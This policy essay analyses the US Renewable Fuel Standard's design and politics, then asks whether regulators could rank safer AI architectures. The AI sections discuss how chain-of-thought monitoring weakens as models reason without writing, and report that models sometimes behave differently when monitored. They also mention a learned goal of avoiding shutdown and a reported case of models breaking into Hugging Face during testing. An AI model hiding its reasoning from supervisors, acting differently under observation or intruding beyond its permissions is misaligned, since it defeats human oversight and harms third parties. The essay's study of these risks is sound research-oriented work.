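The standard requires companies that refine or import petrol and diesel to supply a minimum volume of renewable fuel each year. Congress set the volumes up to 2022 and left the EPA to set later ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)* (2026).

The law sorts fuels by lifecycle emissions, meaning the greenhouse gases from growing the crop, making the fuel and burning it. An "advanced" fuel must emit at least 50% less than petrol or diesel. Cellulosic fuel, which comes from stalks, grass, wood and other fibrous material, must emit at least 60% less. Corn ethanol can never count as advanced. It must emit at least 20% less, but plants that predate the 2007 law are exempt from that requirement.

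Each gallon of renewable fuel comes with a credit. A company that blends the gallon into petrol can detach the credit and sell it. Every refiner must hand in enough credits to cover its obligation. Suppose the EPA sets the total requirement at 12% of a refiner's sales and the advanced requirement at 3% of sales. A refiner that sells 1 billion gallons needs 120 million credits, of which at least 30 million must be advanced. Corn ethanol can supply the other 90 million. A cellulosic gallon counts towards every category it qualifies for, so its credit is usually worth more.

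The credit price makes up the difference between what a fuel costs and what it will sell for. If ethanol costs 30 cents a gallon more to supply than drivers will pay, refiners have to bid about 30 cents for the credit, or nobody will blend the ethanol.

The law also allows waivers. The EPA can lower the volumes if there is too little fuel or if the requirement would cause severe harm. A small refinery can also ask for an exemption because of economic hardship.

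### The cellulosic fuel that never arrived

Congress meant corn ethanol to level off at 15 billion gallons while cellulosic fuel grew from almost nothing to 16 billion, or 44% of the 2022 total. The Congressional Research Service compares the 2007 law with the volumes the EPA actually required:

| Year | Total in the law, billion gallons | Total the EPA required | Cellulosic in the law | Cellulosic the EPA required |
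|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 12.95 | 12.95 | 0.10 | 0.0065 |
| 2013 | 16.55 | 16.55 | 1.00 | 0.0008 |
| 2016 | 22.25 | 18.11 | 4.25 | 0.23 |
| 2019 | 28.00 | 19.92 | 8.50 | 0.42 |
| 2022 | 36.00 | 20.63 | 16.00 | 0.63 |
| 2027 | none set | 25.98 | none set | 1.43 |

*The Biofuels Blueprint* (Gerveni, Hubbs and colleagues, 2026) puts actual use in 2022 at about 20 billion gallons. The EPA set the cellulosic figures close to what it expected companies to make, so they are a rough guide to production. These small volumes are mostly gas from landfills and farm waste, not the liquid fuel Congress had in mind.

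The technology was difficult, and the law gave investors little to rely on. *The Future of Biofuels*, a report from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, cites volatile credit prices, the waiver and the "blend wall" as obstacles to investment. The blend wall exists because most American petrol contains only 10% ethanol, and Americans buy less than 140 billion gallons of petrol a year. Corn ethanol could fill that 10% by itself, so a new cellulosic ethanol plant would have had to take sales from existing producers.

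The waiver protected refiners from having to buy a fuel that did not exist. But a cellulosic producer that needed fifteen years of high credit prices to repay its loans could not count on a required volume that the EPA reset every year. The deadlines for the 1970 exhaust limits had also been postponed, but those limits applied to carmakers, who could do the research themselves, while the fuel law applied to refiners, who only bought cellulosic fuel. In 2013 a federal court struck down the EPA's cellulosic requirement for 2012 because the agency had set it high to encourage production, which refiners could do little to increase. Congress could have released refiners from the target and still guaranteed a price to any plant that produced the fuel.

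### What the extra corn did

*Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) estimates the effects of the 2007 expansion from 2008 to 2016 by comparing what happened with a scenario in which ethanol use met only the 2005 law's requirements. The difference was 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year, which used 1.3 billion bushels of corn after allowing for the leftover grain fed to livestock.

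They first estimated how much this demand raised crop prices, separating its effect from those of weather, stocks and foreign markets. They then used records of 3.6 million fields to estimate how farmers changed their planting when prices rose, and a government land survey to estimate how much pasture and retired farmland farmers ploughed. Finally, they used models of soil and fertiliser to estimate the pollution from these changes.

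| Outcome | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Corn price | +31% | 5% to 70% |
| Soybean price | +19% | −8% to 72% |
| Wheat price | +20% | 2% to 60% |
| Land planted with corn | +2.8 million hectares (8.7%) | 2.4 to 3.1 million |
| All cropland | +2.1 million hectares (2.4%) | 1.8 to 2.5 million |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | +7.5% | 6.6% to 8.4% |
| Nitrate leaching from fields | +5.3% | 4.4% to 6.2% |

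The intervals for land and fertiliser are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about prices. Lark and colleagues used a fixed 30% rise in the corn price in the later steps. If the true rise was 5%, the other effects would be much smaller too.

Ploughing grassland releases carbon from the soil. Lark and colleagues estimated the loss at 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, including carbon that retired fields would have absorbed. Spread over 30 years and 20.8 billion litres of ethanol a year, this comes to 637 grams per litre, or 29.7 grams per megajoule. Nitrous oxide from extra fertiliser adds 9 grams per megajoule, bringing the total to 38.7. In 2010 the EPA had estimated these emissions at −3.8 grams per megajoule, a net reduction.

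They then replaced the domestic land-use estimate with their own figure in three existing calculations of ethanol's carbon intensity, which is its lifecycle emissions per megajoule. Petrol's carbon intensity is 93.1 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule.

| Calculation | Original result | With the new estimate | Compared with petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA (projection for 2022) | 73.2 | 115.7 | 24% higher |
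| California's regulator | 71.0 | 104.7 | 12% higher |
| Argonne National Laboratory | 53.6 | 90.3 | 3% lower |

None of the revised figures meets the 20% cut the law requires. Nearly all of the gap between the EPA's and Argonne's results comes from their estimates of emissions abroad, where farmers may clear land to replace the food lost when American corn becomes fuel. The EPA put these emissions at 30.1 grams and Argonne at 5.4.

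### The dispute over land

Seven researchers from Argonne, Purdue University, the University of Illinois and two consultancies replied the following month in *Comments on “Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard”* (Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues, 2022), which raised objections in nine sections. Argonne and Purdue maintain models that had produced much lower estimates, so they had their own work to defend.

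One was that better yields had made new land unnecessary. By their count, 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol needed 10.9 million acres of corn, but the animal feed left over from making it saved 5.5 million acres and higher yields since 2008 saved another 9.6 million, leaving 4.3 million acres to spare. Lark and colleagues answered in *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022) that yields would probably have risen without the law. This is convincing, because without the ethanol those higher yields could have freed still more land.

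The critics had a stronger argument about soil. They examined satellite images of two counties and found that many fields marked as new cropland had been farmed within the previous ten years. Such soil holds less carbon than old grassland, so they thought the estimated carbon loss might be two to eight times too high in some places. Lark and colleagues replied that they had taken the amount of converted land from a government survey, not from satellites, and that their soil model was based partly on data from previously ploughed or grazed grassland. Both sides agreed that there were few direct measurements.

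The critics also thought the 9 grams for fertiliser counted the same emissions twice. Lark and colleagues showed that the EPA's calculation keeps the two items separate, but this does not resolve the same objection to Argonne's calculation.

If the critics are right about fertiliser and the carbon loss was half the estimate, ethanol would be about 1% cleaner than petrol using the EPA's figures for everything else, and about 29% cleaner using Argonne's. So the result depends heavily on soil carbon in the United States and land clearing abroad, the two hardest things to measure.

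In December, Falconi and colleagues objected in *Inconsistencies in domestic land use change study* (2022) that the corn prices in the no-expansion scenario were below farmers' costs in 8 of 11 years. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues stood by their price analysis in *Reply to Falconi et al* (2022).

Another objection was that the law did not cause all this ethanol use. Refiners also wanted ethanol to raise octane, the fuel's resistance to engine knock, and to replace MTBE, an additive that many states had banned. EPA's *Biofuels and the Environment* (2025) concludes that the standard had only a "modest" effect on biofuel use and therefore did only modest environmental harm. Lark and colleagues accept that their results describe the effects of demand for corn ethanol, whatever caused that demand. If the law caused less of the growth, it also caused less of the damage, but that does not make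 each gallon any cleaner.

Later estimates have not converged. Purdue's model gave 27 grams per megajoule for land-use change in 2010 and 12 in 2017, according to Resources for the Future's *Indirect Land-Use Change*, but critics dispute the revisions that lowered the figure. For jet fuel made from corn ethanol, Resources for the Future's *Lowering the Carbon Intensity of Ethanol-to-Jet Aviation Fuel* cites estimates of 25.1 grams from an international aviation body and 9.0 from a laboratory.

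Estimates of ethanol's land-use emissions depend heavily on how much farmers raise yields when prices rise. If a 10% price rise increases yields by 2.5%, as Purdue's model has assumed, 90 million acres of corn produce as much extra grain as 2.25 million new acres would. If yields do not respond at all, as the first major study assumed in 2008, that grain has to come from somewhere else. The industry's claim in the Renewable Fuels Association's *Setting the Record Straight* (2026) that ethanol cuts emissions by 49% relies on a low estimate of land-use emissions.

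### How a constituency forms

The people who defend ethanol because their income depends on it include plant owners and their workers, corn growers, and the banks that lend to the plants and growers. A participant in Resources for the Future's discussions put the value of the credits at roughly $24 billion in 2023, or about $1.15 each. Even if drivers paid all of it, the cost would be about $70 per American a year, too little for most people to notice. The benefits go largely to farmers, who are concentrated in a few states with two senators each. One of those states, Iowa, long held the first presidential nominating contest.

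Land prices make repeal even harder. Suppose ethanol adds 50 cents to the price of a bushel and an acre yields 175 bushels. The acre earns an extra $87.50 a year, and a buyer who wants a 4% return will pay about $2,200 more for it. The farmer who owned the land in 2007 keeps that gain. Whoever buys the land later earns only a normal return, but would lose about $2,200 an acre if Congress repealed the law. The owner of a mortgaged 500-acre farm would lose about $1.1 million. In 1975, the economist Gordon Tullock called this problem the transitional gains trap.

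The credit market creates supporters of the mandate outside farming. Refiners that built renewable diesel plants now want high required volumes, and repeal would make any credits they have saved worthless. Resources for the Future reports an unusual alliance between farm groups and parts of the oil industry in favour of higher volumes.

Repeal would also undo only part of the damage the law has done, whereas cancelling the breeder reactor at least stopped the spending at once. Lark and colleagues expect a cut in the required volume to have a smaller effect than an increase, because the plants already exist and can keep selling ethanol. Land that farmers have cleared may not return to grass.

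### Blending limits, exemptions and tax credits

The industry's remedy for the blend wall is E15, petrol with up to 15% ethanol, which federal rules have restricted in summer. Some carmakers do not honour warranties on certain vehicles if they run on fuel with more than 10% ethanol, and many storage tanks and pumps would need changes. In May 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to allow E15 all year. To win over small refiners, the bill would also cut their obligations by 75% from 2028 and forbid the EPA to shift the difference to other companies. A Senate committee considered a similar measure in August but did not approve it.

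The fight over exempting small refineries is about who pays. If the EPA grants exemptions and does nothing more, demand for biofuel falls. If it adds the missing volume to later years' requirements, other refiners have to buy more. The EPA added back 70% of the exemptions it had granted before August 2026, which raised the total requirements to 26.81 billion gallons for 2026 and 27.02 billion for 2027 (Neeley, *RFS Final Rule*, 2026). On 31 August 2026 it exempted 29 small refineries, 11 of them partially, from 1.76 billion credits for 2025, almost 8% of that year's requirement (Jones, *Small Refinery Exemptions Shift RFS Debate*, 2026). In October it proposed adding all of that volume to later years too (AgriNews, *EPA proposes reallocation of SRE volumes*, 2026).

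The March 2026 rule that set these volumes also removed electricity from the list of renewable fuels. Electricity made from farm or landfill gas could otherwise have earned credits when used to charge electric cars, which would have supported a rival to ethanol. In a fact sheet, the EPA (2026) said such credits "were never about helping farmers". The EPA also plans to give imported fuels and crops half the credit of American ones from 2028.

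In 2025 Congress cut support for many kinds of renewable energy but extended the 45Z clean fuel tax credit by two years. The credit pays more for fuels with lower emissions. Congress told the Treasury to leave emissions from indirect land-use change out of the calculation, which raised payments for crop-based fuels with no change in how they are made.

Some members of Congress have proposed repeal. By July 2026, environmental groups, refiners and gas producers had all sued over the March rule. The refiners' trade association both challenged the rule and asked to help the EPA defend it. Much of this litigation is about who gets credits and who must buy them.

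### The case for keeping the standard

Defenders say the law has done what Congress wanted. It has raised farm incomes, and ethanol lets refiners raise octane without MTBE or some of petrol's more toxic ingredients. The Renewable Fuels Association argues that the mandate opened a market that oil companies had controlled. The argument has some merit, because a refiner that owns the pumps has little reason to sell a rival's fuel.

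The security argument is weaker than it was in 2007, since the United States now exports more oil than it imports. Officials expect the new volumes to replace 300,000 barrels of foreign oil a day, according to RFD-TV's *EPA Finalizes Long-Awaited “Set 2” Renewable Fuel Standards*. That is about 1.5 percent of the roughly 20 million barrels Americans use each day. But a disruption abroad would still raise American fuel prices, so even a small domestic alternative has some value.

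The law has succeeded in raising farm income, which is a legitimate aim. But Congress could pay farmers directly without requiring them to grow more corn.

A constituency can also protect a good policy. What it defends depends partly on how the law rewards it. General Motors defended the exhaust limits because it had invested in catalytic converters, and that investment paid off only if cars became cleaner. An ethanol producer, by contrast, earns the same credit from the fuel standard whether its fuel barely qualifies or emits far less than petrol.

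### Provisions that keep a choice reversible

If a policy has an expiry date, its supporters must win a new vote to keep it, rather than its opponents having to find a majority to end it. Congress let its 45-cent tax credit for blending ethanol expire at the end of 2011, when budgets were tight. The industry could accept this because the mandate still guaranteed most of its sales. Expiry dates worked less well for the biodiesel credit. Congress repeatedly let it lapse and then restored it retroactively, so producers could neither count on the money nor rule it out. The fuel standard itself has no expiry date. Its yearly targets ended in 2022, but the law requires the EPA to keep setting new ones.

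Review triggers have also been weak. The 2007 law required a report on the program's environmental effects every three years, so five were due by the end of 2022. The EPA has published three, in 2011, 2018 and 2025 (Voegele, *EPA publishes third RFS impact report*, 2025). The agriculture secretary promptly objected to the third (Biofuels Digest, *EPA publishes third RFS impact report but USDA disagrees with assessment*, 2025). The law did not require the EPA to change the volumes in response to its findings, and by 2022 the agency had never revised them on environmental grounds. The courts have constrained the EPA more. In June 2025 a federal appeals court sent the 2023–2025 volumes back to the agency because it had ignored its own review of the climate evidence, though the volumes stayed in force.

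A law can make revision more automatic by requiring an agency to rewrite a target after a large enough failure. The fuel law requires this when the EPA has waived a volume by at least half in one year, or by a fifth two years in a row. Cellulosic fuel fell short of its target by more than half from the start, but the law did not let the EPA rewrite volumes for any year before 2016, and the agency did not rewrite any volumes until 2022.

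California rewards measured carbon reductions instead of gallons. Since 2011, its Low Carbon Fuel Standard has required the average carbon intensity of the state's fuels to fall. If the limit is 80 grams per megajoule, a fuel at 60 earns credit for 20 grams. If the producer cuts it to 50, the credit rises to 30. Under the federal standard, that improvement might earn nothing. Suppliers responded with renewable diesel and gas from manure, and corn ethanol plants made small improvements that kept them competitive. However, some of the cleaner fuel was just moved to California from other states.

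Paying by result also shifts the political fight to how results are measured. California's regulator added 30 grams to corn ethanol's emissions score for land-use change in 2009, then cut the figure to about 20 in a 2014 revision. Ethanol producers want it lower still. Neeley (2025), in *California Overestimates Corn Ethanol GHG Emissions By Up to 400%*, describes a report their trade association commissioned that year, which called the figure up to 400% too high. The effect on emissions may be smaller than the dispute suggests. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The social inefficiency of regulating indirect land use change due to biofuels*, estimated that counting these emissions in a national standard would reduce cumulative emissions by only another 1.3 to 2.6%.

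A government can limit the share of any one variant without a precise estimate of its effects. European officials thought the land-use models were too uncertain to use in scoring each fuel, so the EU limits fuels from food and feed crops to 7% of a country's transport energy, or to one percentage point above the country's 2020 share if that is lower. It is also phasing out most palm oil fuel by 2030. The cap treats the best and worst crop fuels alike, and it makes waste oils more valuable, which can encourage people to produce more waste.

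The American law also has a cap, which limits corn ethanol to 15 billion gallons of the total. When cellulosic fuel failed to appear, the cap stopped corn ethanol from taking its place. Lark and colleagues estimate that each extra billion gallons raises corn prices by 5.6%, so filling even 5 billion gallons of the gap with corn ethanol might have raised them by about 28%. But in nearly every year since 2017, the EPA has set the rest of the requirement to leave room for the full 15 billion gallons, and the industry now treats the limit as a guaranteed market. Congress could have made the cap shrink on a published schedule, as the ozone treaty did for HCFCs, so that anyone building a plant or buying a cornfield would have known what to expect.

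## Whether a regulator could identify a safer AI architecture

"AI architecture" can refer to three parts of an AI system, and a rule favouring a safer architecture would have to name one of them. The model's internal design is how the layers of its neural network pass numbers to each other. The training objective is the score that training is designed to raise, such as how well the model predicts the next word or how highly people rate its answers. The system around the model includes the tools it can use, the files and accounts it can reach, and how long it may work before a person checks the results.

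A company can change one of these without changing the others. If it gives a chatbot a web browser and the password to a firm's email, the internal design and the training stay the same, but mistakes can do much more damage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) notes that the potential harm from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grows with their access and with the stakes of the task.

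Researchers have proposed several designs as safer:

| Proposal | Part it mainly changes | Claim for its safety |
|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Internal design | People can check the model's working |
| Scientist AI | Training objective | A model that only predicts has no goals of its own to pursue |
| Guaranteed safe AI | System around the model | A mathematical proof limits what the system can do |
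| Narrow or tool-like systems | Training data, or the system around the model | A system with less knowledge or access can do less harm |

### Readable and hidden reasoning

Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks that process text as tokens, which are roughly words. Many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this helps anyone who supervises them. Inside a transformer, information moves only from the first layer to the last. To build on a result from a late layer, the model has to write a token and read it back.

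Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation. The model can then do at most 100 steps in a row without writing anything. A problem that needs 1,000 sequential steps takes ten passes through the layers, so the model has to write at least nine tokens before it can finish. Hard problems therefore leave a written trace, which people can usually read because the models learned to write from human text. A second AI system can also scan the trace for signs of trouble, and models that misbehaved in tests often wrote down what they were about to do.

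A hidden-state model skips the writing. In the designs analysed in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), the model takes the numbers from its last layer and feeds them back in as its next input:

h = F(question, earlier thoughts), next thought = g(h).

F is the transformer, and g either passes the numbers on unchanged or adjusts them. After a set number of rounds, the model writes its answer. Trainers teach one such design, COCONUT, to do this by gradually replacing written steps with hidden ones. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, whereas 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each can carry up to 64,000 bits. Each hidden step could therefore pass on far more than a written one, but a supervisor would see only a list of numbers.

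Published hidden-state models are competitive on some tasks and behind on others. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that forms short thoughts while it is still reading the question. The model did better than earlier hidden-state methods but worse than written reasoning on maths problems. It matched written reasoning on two-step questions, with less delay, and beat it on tasks that involve tracking a changing situation. It also shows how hard it would be to write a rule that separates hidden from written reasoning, because its thoughts begin as tokens, which a person could in principle read, before the model converts them back into numbers.

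In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used an AI system to score models' written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored high on difficult problems. The team warned that the scores describe a model's default behaviour and cannot replace tests on models that deliberately hide their reasoning.

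AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to set out ways that oversight could weaken. By December, AISI's own tests had found that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some were weakening faster than AISI's researchers had anticipated.

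One of these tests measured the hardest maths problems a model can solve without writing any steps. The earlier models that AISI tested could solve problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. As models do more without writing, fewer dangerous tasks will require a written plan.

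OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes models easier or harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Models can do more unwritten reasoning if they predict text better or have certain changes to their internal design. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor this way as they become more capable.

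A ban on hidden-state models would therefore not be enough to keep reasoning readable, because ordinary transformers are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. An official would also struggle to find out why a particular model had changed. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) cites a September report in The Information that OpenAI was trying a technique that shows less of a model's reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's score alone cannot show how much of its improvement came from a new internal design and how much from general progress. To separate the two, a regulator would need the company's design documents and test results from intermediate versions.

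Some researchers object that the written text was never the real reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites experiments in which the numbers inside a model could be used to predict whether its answer would be right before it had written out the relevant steps. Korbak and colleagues accept that the text is incomplete, but reply that it can still be useful and that a model has to write out some of its working when a problem is hard enough. This reply is sound for present transformers, but it will apply to fewer problems as models get better at reasoning without writing. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Supervisors therefore need to check a model's actions as well.

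Requiring readable reasoning would sacrifice little capability today, since many of the strongest models already write theirs out, although writing takes time and computing power. The sacrifice would grow if models that reason in hidden states became more capable than those that reason in text. Winter (2026) holds in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability must not reduce our ability to scrutinise AI. Nobody yet knows how much capability would be lost by following that principle. Korbak and colleagues also warn against committing firmly to present practice. Training that directly corrects a model's reasoning might make the model safer, even if it made the text less reliable as evidence.

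### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to change the training objective. Today's models learn to imitate human text and then receive rewards for results or for answers that people like. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that both stages can produce goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to bring them about.

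*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a predictor. Software would first relabel most of the training text, so that "this drug is harmless" becomes "the manufacturer wrote in 2019 that this drug is harmless". The model would then estimate separately whether the drug is harmless, treating that as one possible explanation of what people wrote. It would learn to predict what people say without treating it as true.

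Training would also use only a fixed set of past data, so it would never reward the model for what happens after someone uses its predictions. A model that was instead rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to forecast bank runs, because a public forecast of a bank run can cause one.

Separate code would control which predictions the system releases. Before the system answers a question, the code would use the model to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system answers and if it doesn't. Suppose these probabilities are 3% and 1%. Answering would then roughly triple the odds of harm, from 1:99 to 3:97. If the operator allows the odds to double at most, the system would withhold the answer.

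The central safety result is an upper limit:

chance that training produces a dangerous model ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group all possible models by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous models in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous model is at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a complicated harm would require many wrong answers that fit together, and that C is small because training never rewards harmful results. But they have not measured either number in a working system. With the same R and a C of one billion, the limit would be 1, which no probability can exceed anyway.

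LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build the system. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the relabelling software but gives no finished method. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page featured theoretical papers and experiments on small existing models, but no test results for a Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organisation plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

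Canada and Germany have already backed this candidate. In February they named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). In September they committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars, LawZero (2026) announced. The funding does not stop anyone from building other designs, so backing the wrong design would do much less harm than mandating it. The history of the breeder reactor suggests that the funders should decide, before many jobs depend on their support, which results would end it.

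LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right, customers pay for more than accuracy, and many want agents that write and run software. A standard way to teach such skills is reinforcement learning on the results of a model's actions, but the Scientist AI's training rules this out. Until LawZero has a working system, nobody can measure how much this restriction reduces capability.

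The hardest problem for the proposal is that a programmer can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and repeat. Bengio and colleagues state that their result does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is now studying how to extend the approach to agents.

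### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee, because tests alone can miss serious faults. OpenAI spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

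The approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it does not. For an AI system that balances an electricity grid, the world model would include the equations for how power flows. The specification might require that no line carry more than its rated load. The verifier would have to show that no command the system can give would overload a line.

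Engineers can write equations for a power grid, but nobody has comparable equations for everything a general assistant might affect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even "harm" is hard to define formally. A proof also holds only as far as the world model is accurate. If the model of the grid omits how lines sag in hot weather, the system could cause a fire without violating the specification. Requiring a proof therefore reduces capability only slightly where good equations exist, but drastically if a government demands one for every use.

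Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has put £59 million into a programme to develop this approach, which Dalrymple designed, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that leading models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA also now says that the programme's assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available proved false. In May 2026 the new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become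 less likely, and that £18 million meant for adapting AI models would go to verification tools instead.

ARIA changed course about eighteen months after the programme began, whereas the American government kept trying to build the Clinch River reactor for eight years after the case for it had collapsed. But the programme's main product will now be a toolkit that helps AI agents write software and prove it correct, first for cybersecurity. The toolkit could be very useful and still not help a regulator work out how to make a general AI system safe.

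Researchers have proved narrower results. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) studied PocketFlow, a very small program that connects a language model to tools. The paper assumed that the model might request any action the program can represent, and proved that a software layer around the model always enforces the layer's limits. The proof holds regardless of how the model was trained. This method suits a rule such as "never delete a file outside this folder", but it cannot establish that the text the model writes inside the folder is accurate or harmless.

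### Narrow and tool-like systems

A simpler option is to build less general agents. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper lists three ways to do this: train the system in a single field, limit the actions it can take, or let it plan only a short way ahead. A system that reads X-rays, for example, does not need to write software or connect to the internet.

People were using narrow systems, such as chess programs, spam filters and programs that predict the shapes of proteins, before general AI agents existed. This long record is little evidence of whether narrow systems are safer than general agents, because they cannot do most of what a general agent does. A company that wants one system to read a customer's complaint, find the fault and repair the software would have to buy several narrow systems and pay people to connect their work.

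A narrow AI system is not always safe. A criminal could do great damage with one that only finds weaknesses in software. Limits on a general model's tools are also easy to undo. If a company makes a model tool-like by taking away its permissions, a customer may be able to restore them in an afternoon.

An official would also have to define where a tool ends and an agent begins. In a non-technical overview, LawZero's researchers describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the actions available to a system, each a matter of degree. A rule could limit the available actions, since an inspector can list them, but goal-directedness is much harder to measure.

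### Whether the evidence supports a ranking

An official could not rank these four proposals on the evidence available in December 2026. Companies already sell models that write out their reasoning, and independent testers have found faults in them. The Scientist AI has no recorded faults, but it has had no comparable tests. Rickover's warning about reactors that exist only on paper applies here too. Narrow systems exist, but they do different jobs.

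The official may not need to choose just one, because the proposals can be combined. A company could run a model with readable reasoning inside verified software and use a Scientist AI to check its actions. LawZero intends its system to serve at first as a guardrail for other companies' models.

The evidence does support two more limited judgements. A given model can do less damage if it has fewer permissions. And if two models are otherwise alike, the one with readable reasoning gives supervisors more information, although that advantage is shrinking.

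### A comparison that could rank designs

To judge which design is safer, testers would have to compare designs at equal capability. Suppose Design A completes 600 of 1,000 tasks and takes two seriously unauthorised actions, while Design B completes 300 and takes one. Both take one such action for every 300 tasks they complete, so B's lower count doesn't show that it is safer. Testers could give B more computing time until it completes as many tasks as A, then count the unauthorised actions again. If B still completes fewer tasks however much time it gets, they should report that gap as a drawback of choosing B.

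A regulator must also give every design the same tests. Emmons and colleagues' scores could not be used to compare readable and hidden reasoning, because a hidden-state model has no text to score. Korbak and colleagues suggest measuring directly how often supervisors catch misbehaviour. Testers could give each team of supervisors the same budget and let them use any evidence the design provides, including text, internal numbers and records of actions. A hidden-state model might do well if researchers had learned to interpret its numbers. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent* describes tools called probes, which read information from a model's internal numbers and sometimes gave a more accurate picture than the model's own output.

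Testers would need about 24,000 trials of each design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level. Running that many trials is practical for software, though it never was for reactors. Those trials would still miss a failure that happens once in ten million tasks, and a widely used system could complete that many tasks in a day. For failures this rare, a proof about the surrounding software would be more useful than additional trials.

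People with no stake in the result should run the tests, because a developer has reason to favour its own design, just as August Dvorak had reason to favour his keyboard. AISI already tests models from several companies before release. But 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes perform differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, so a good laboratory result could be as misleading as Volkswagen's emissions tests. Testers should therefore compare their results with records of ordinary use, which only the companies hold.

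Finally, testers should repeat the comparison with the models given different tools, because a design that is safe in one use may not be safe in another. A model that answers a doctor's questions may make mistakes that the doctor notices. If the same model can also change prescriptions, some of those mistakes will reach patients before the doctor notices them. Testers could try each design without tools, with tools that only look up information, and with tools that can spend money or alter records. If one design was safest without tools and another was safest with them, a rule would have to specify the use as well as the design.

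## How a regulator could steer AI design

Nobody can yet rank the proposed AI architectures by safety, so a regulator who wants safer ones has to influence companies' choices without knowing which design is best. The need for compatibility gives the regulator little reason to influence them, because most models take in and produce ordinary text, and this common format usually lets a business move to another company's model with modest changes to its software.

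Harm to third parties is a better reason for a regulator to steer design. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. Hugging Face was neither the developer nor a customer in that test, so it could not have protected itself by choosing a safer product.

### Arguments for and against steering

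Many supporters of steering start from differential technology development, the idea that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in the early 2000s. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, advocates a recent version called "defensive acceleration", in which developers concentrate on technologies that favour defenders.

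Sorting technologies into the two groups is difficult. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps whoever gets it first, so it can go from protective to dangerous within months. Research on reading a model's internal numbers is easier to classify because it would help supervisors whichever design wins, but it could also help companies build more capable models.

Opponents would leave the direction of research to companies and scientists. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer favours "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) makes a more detailed case for caution in regulating, citing growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to interpret and to keep to their users' intentions. A limit on model size meant to reduce risk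 could therefore block the models that would reduce it most.

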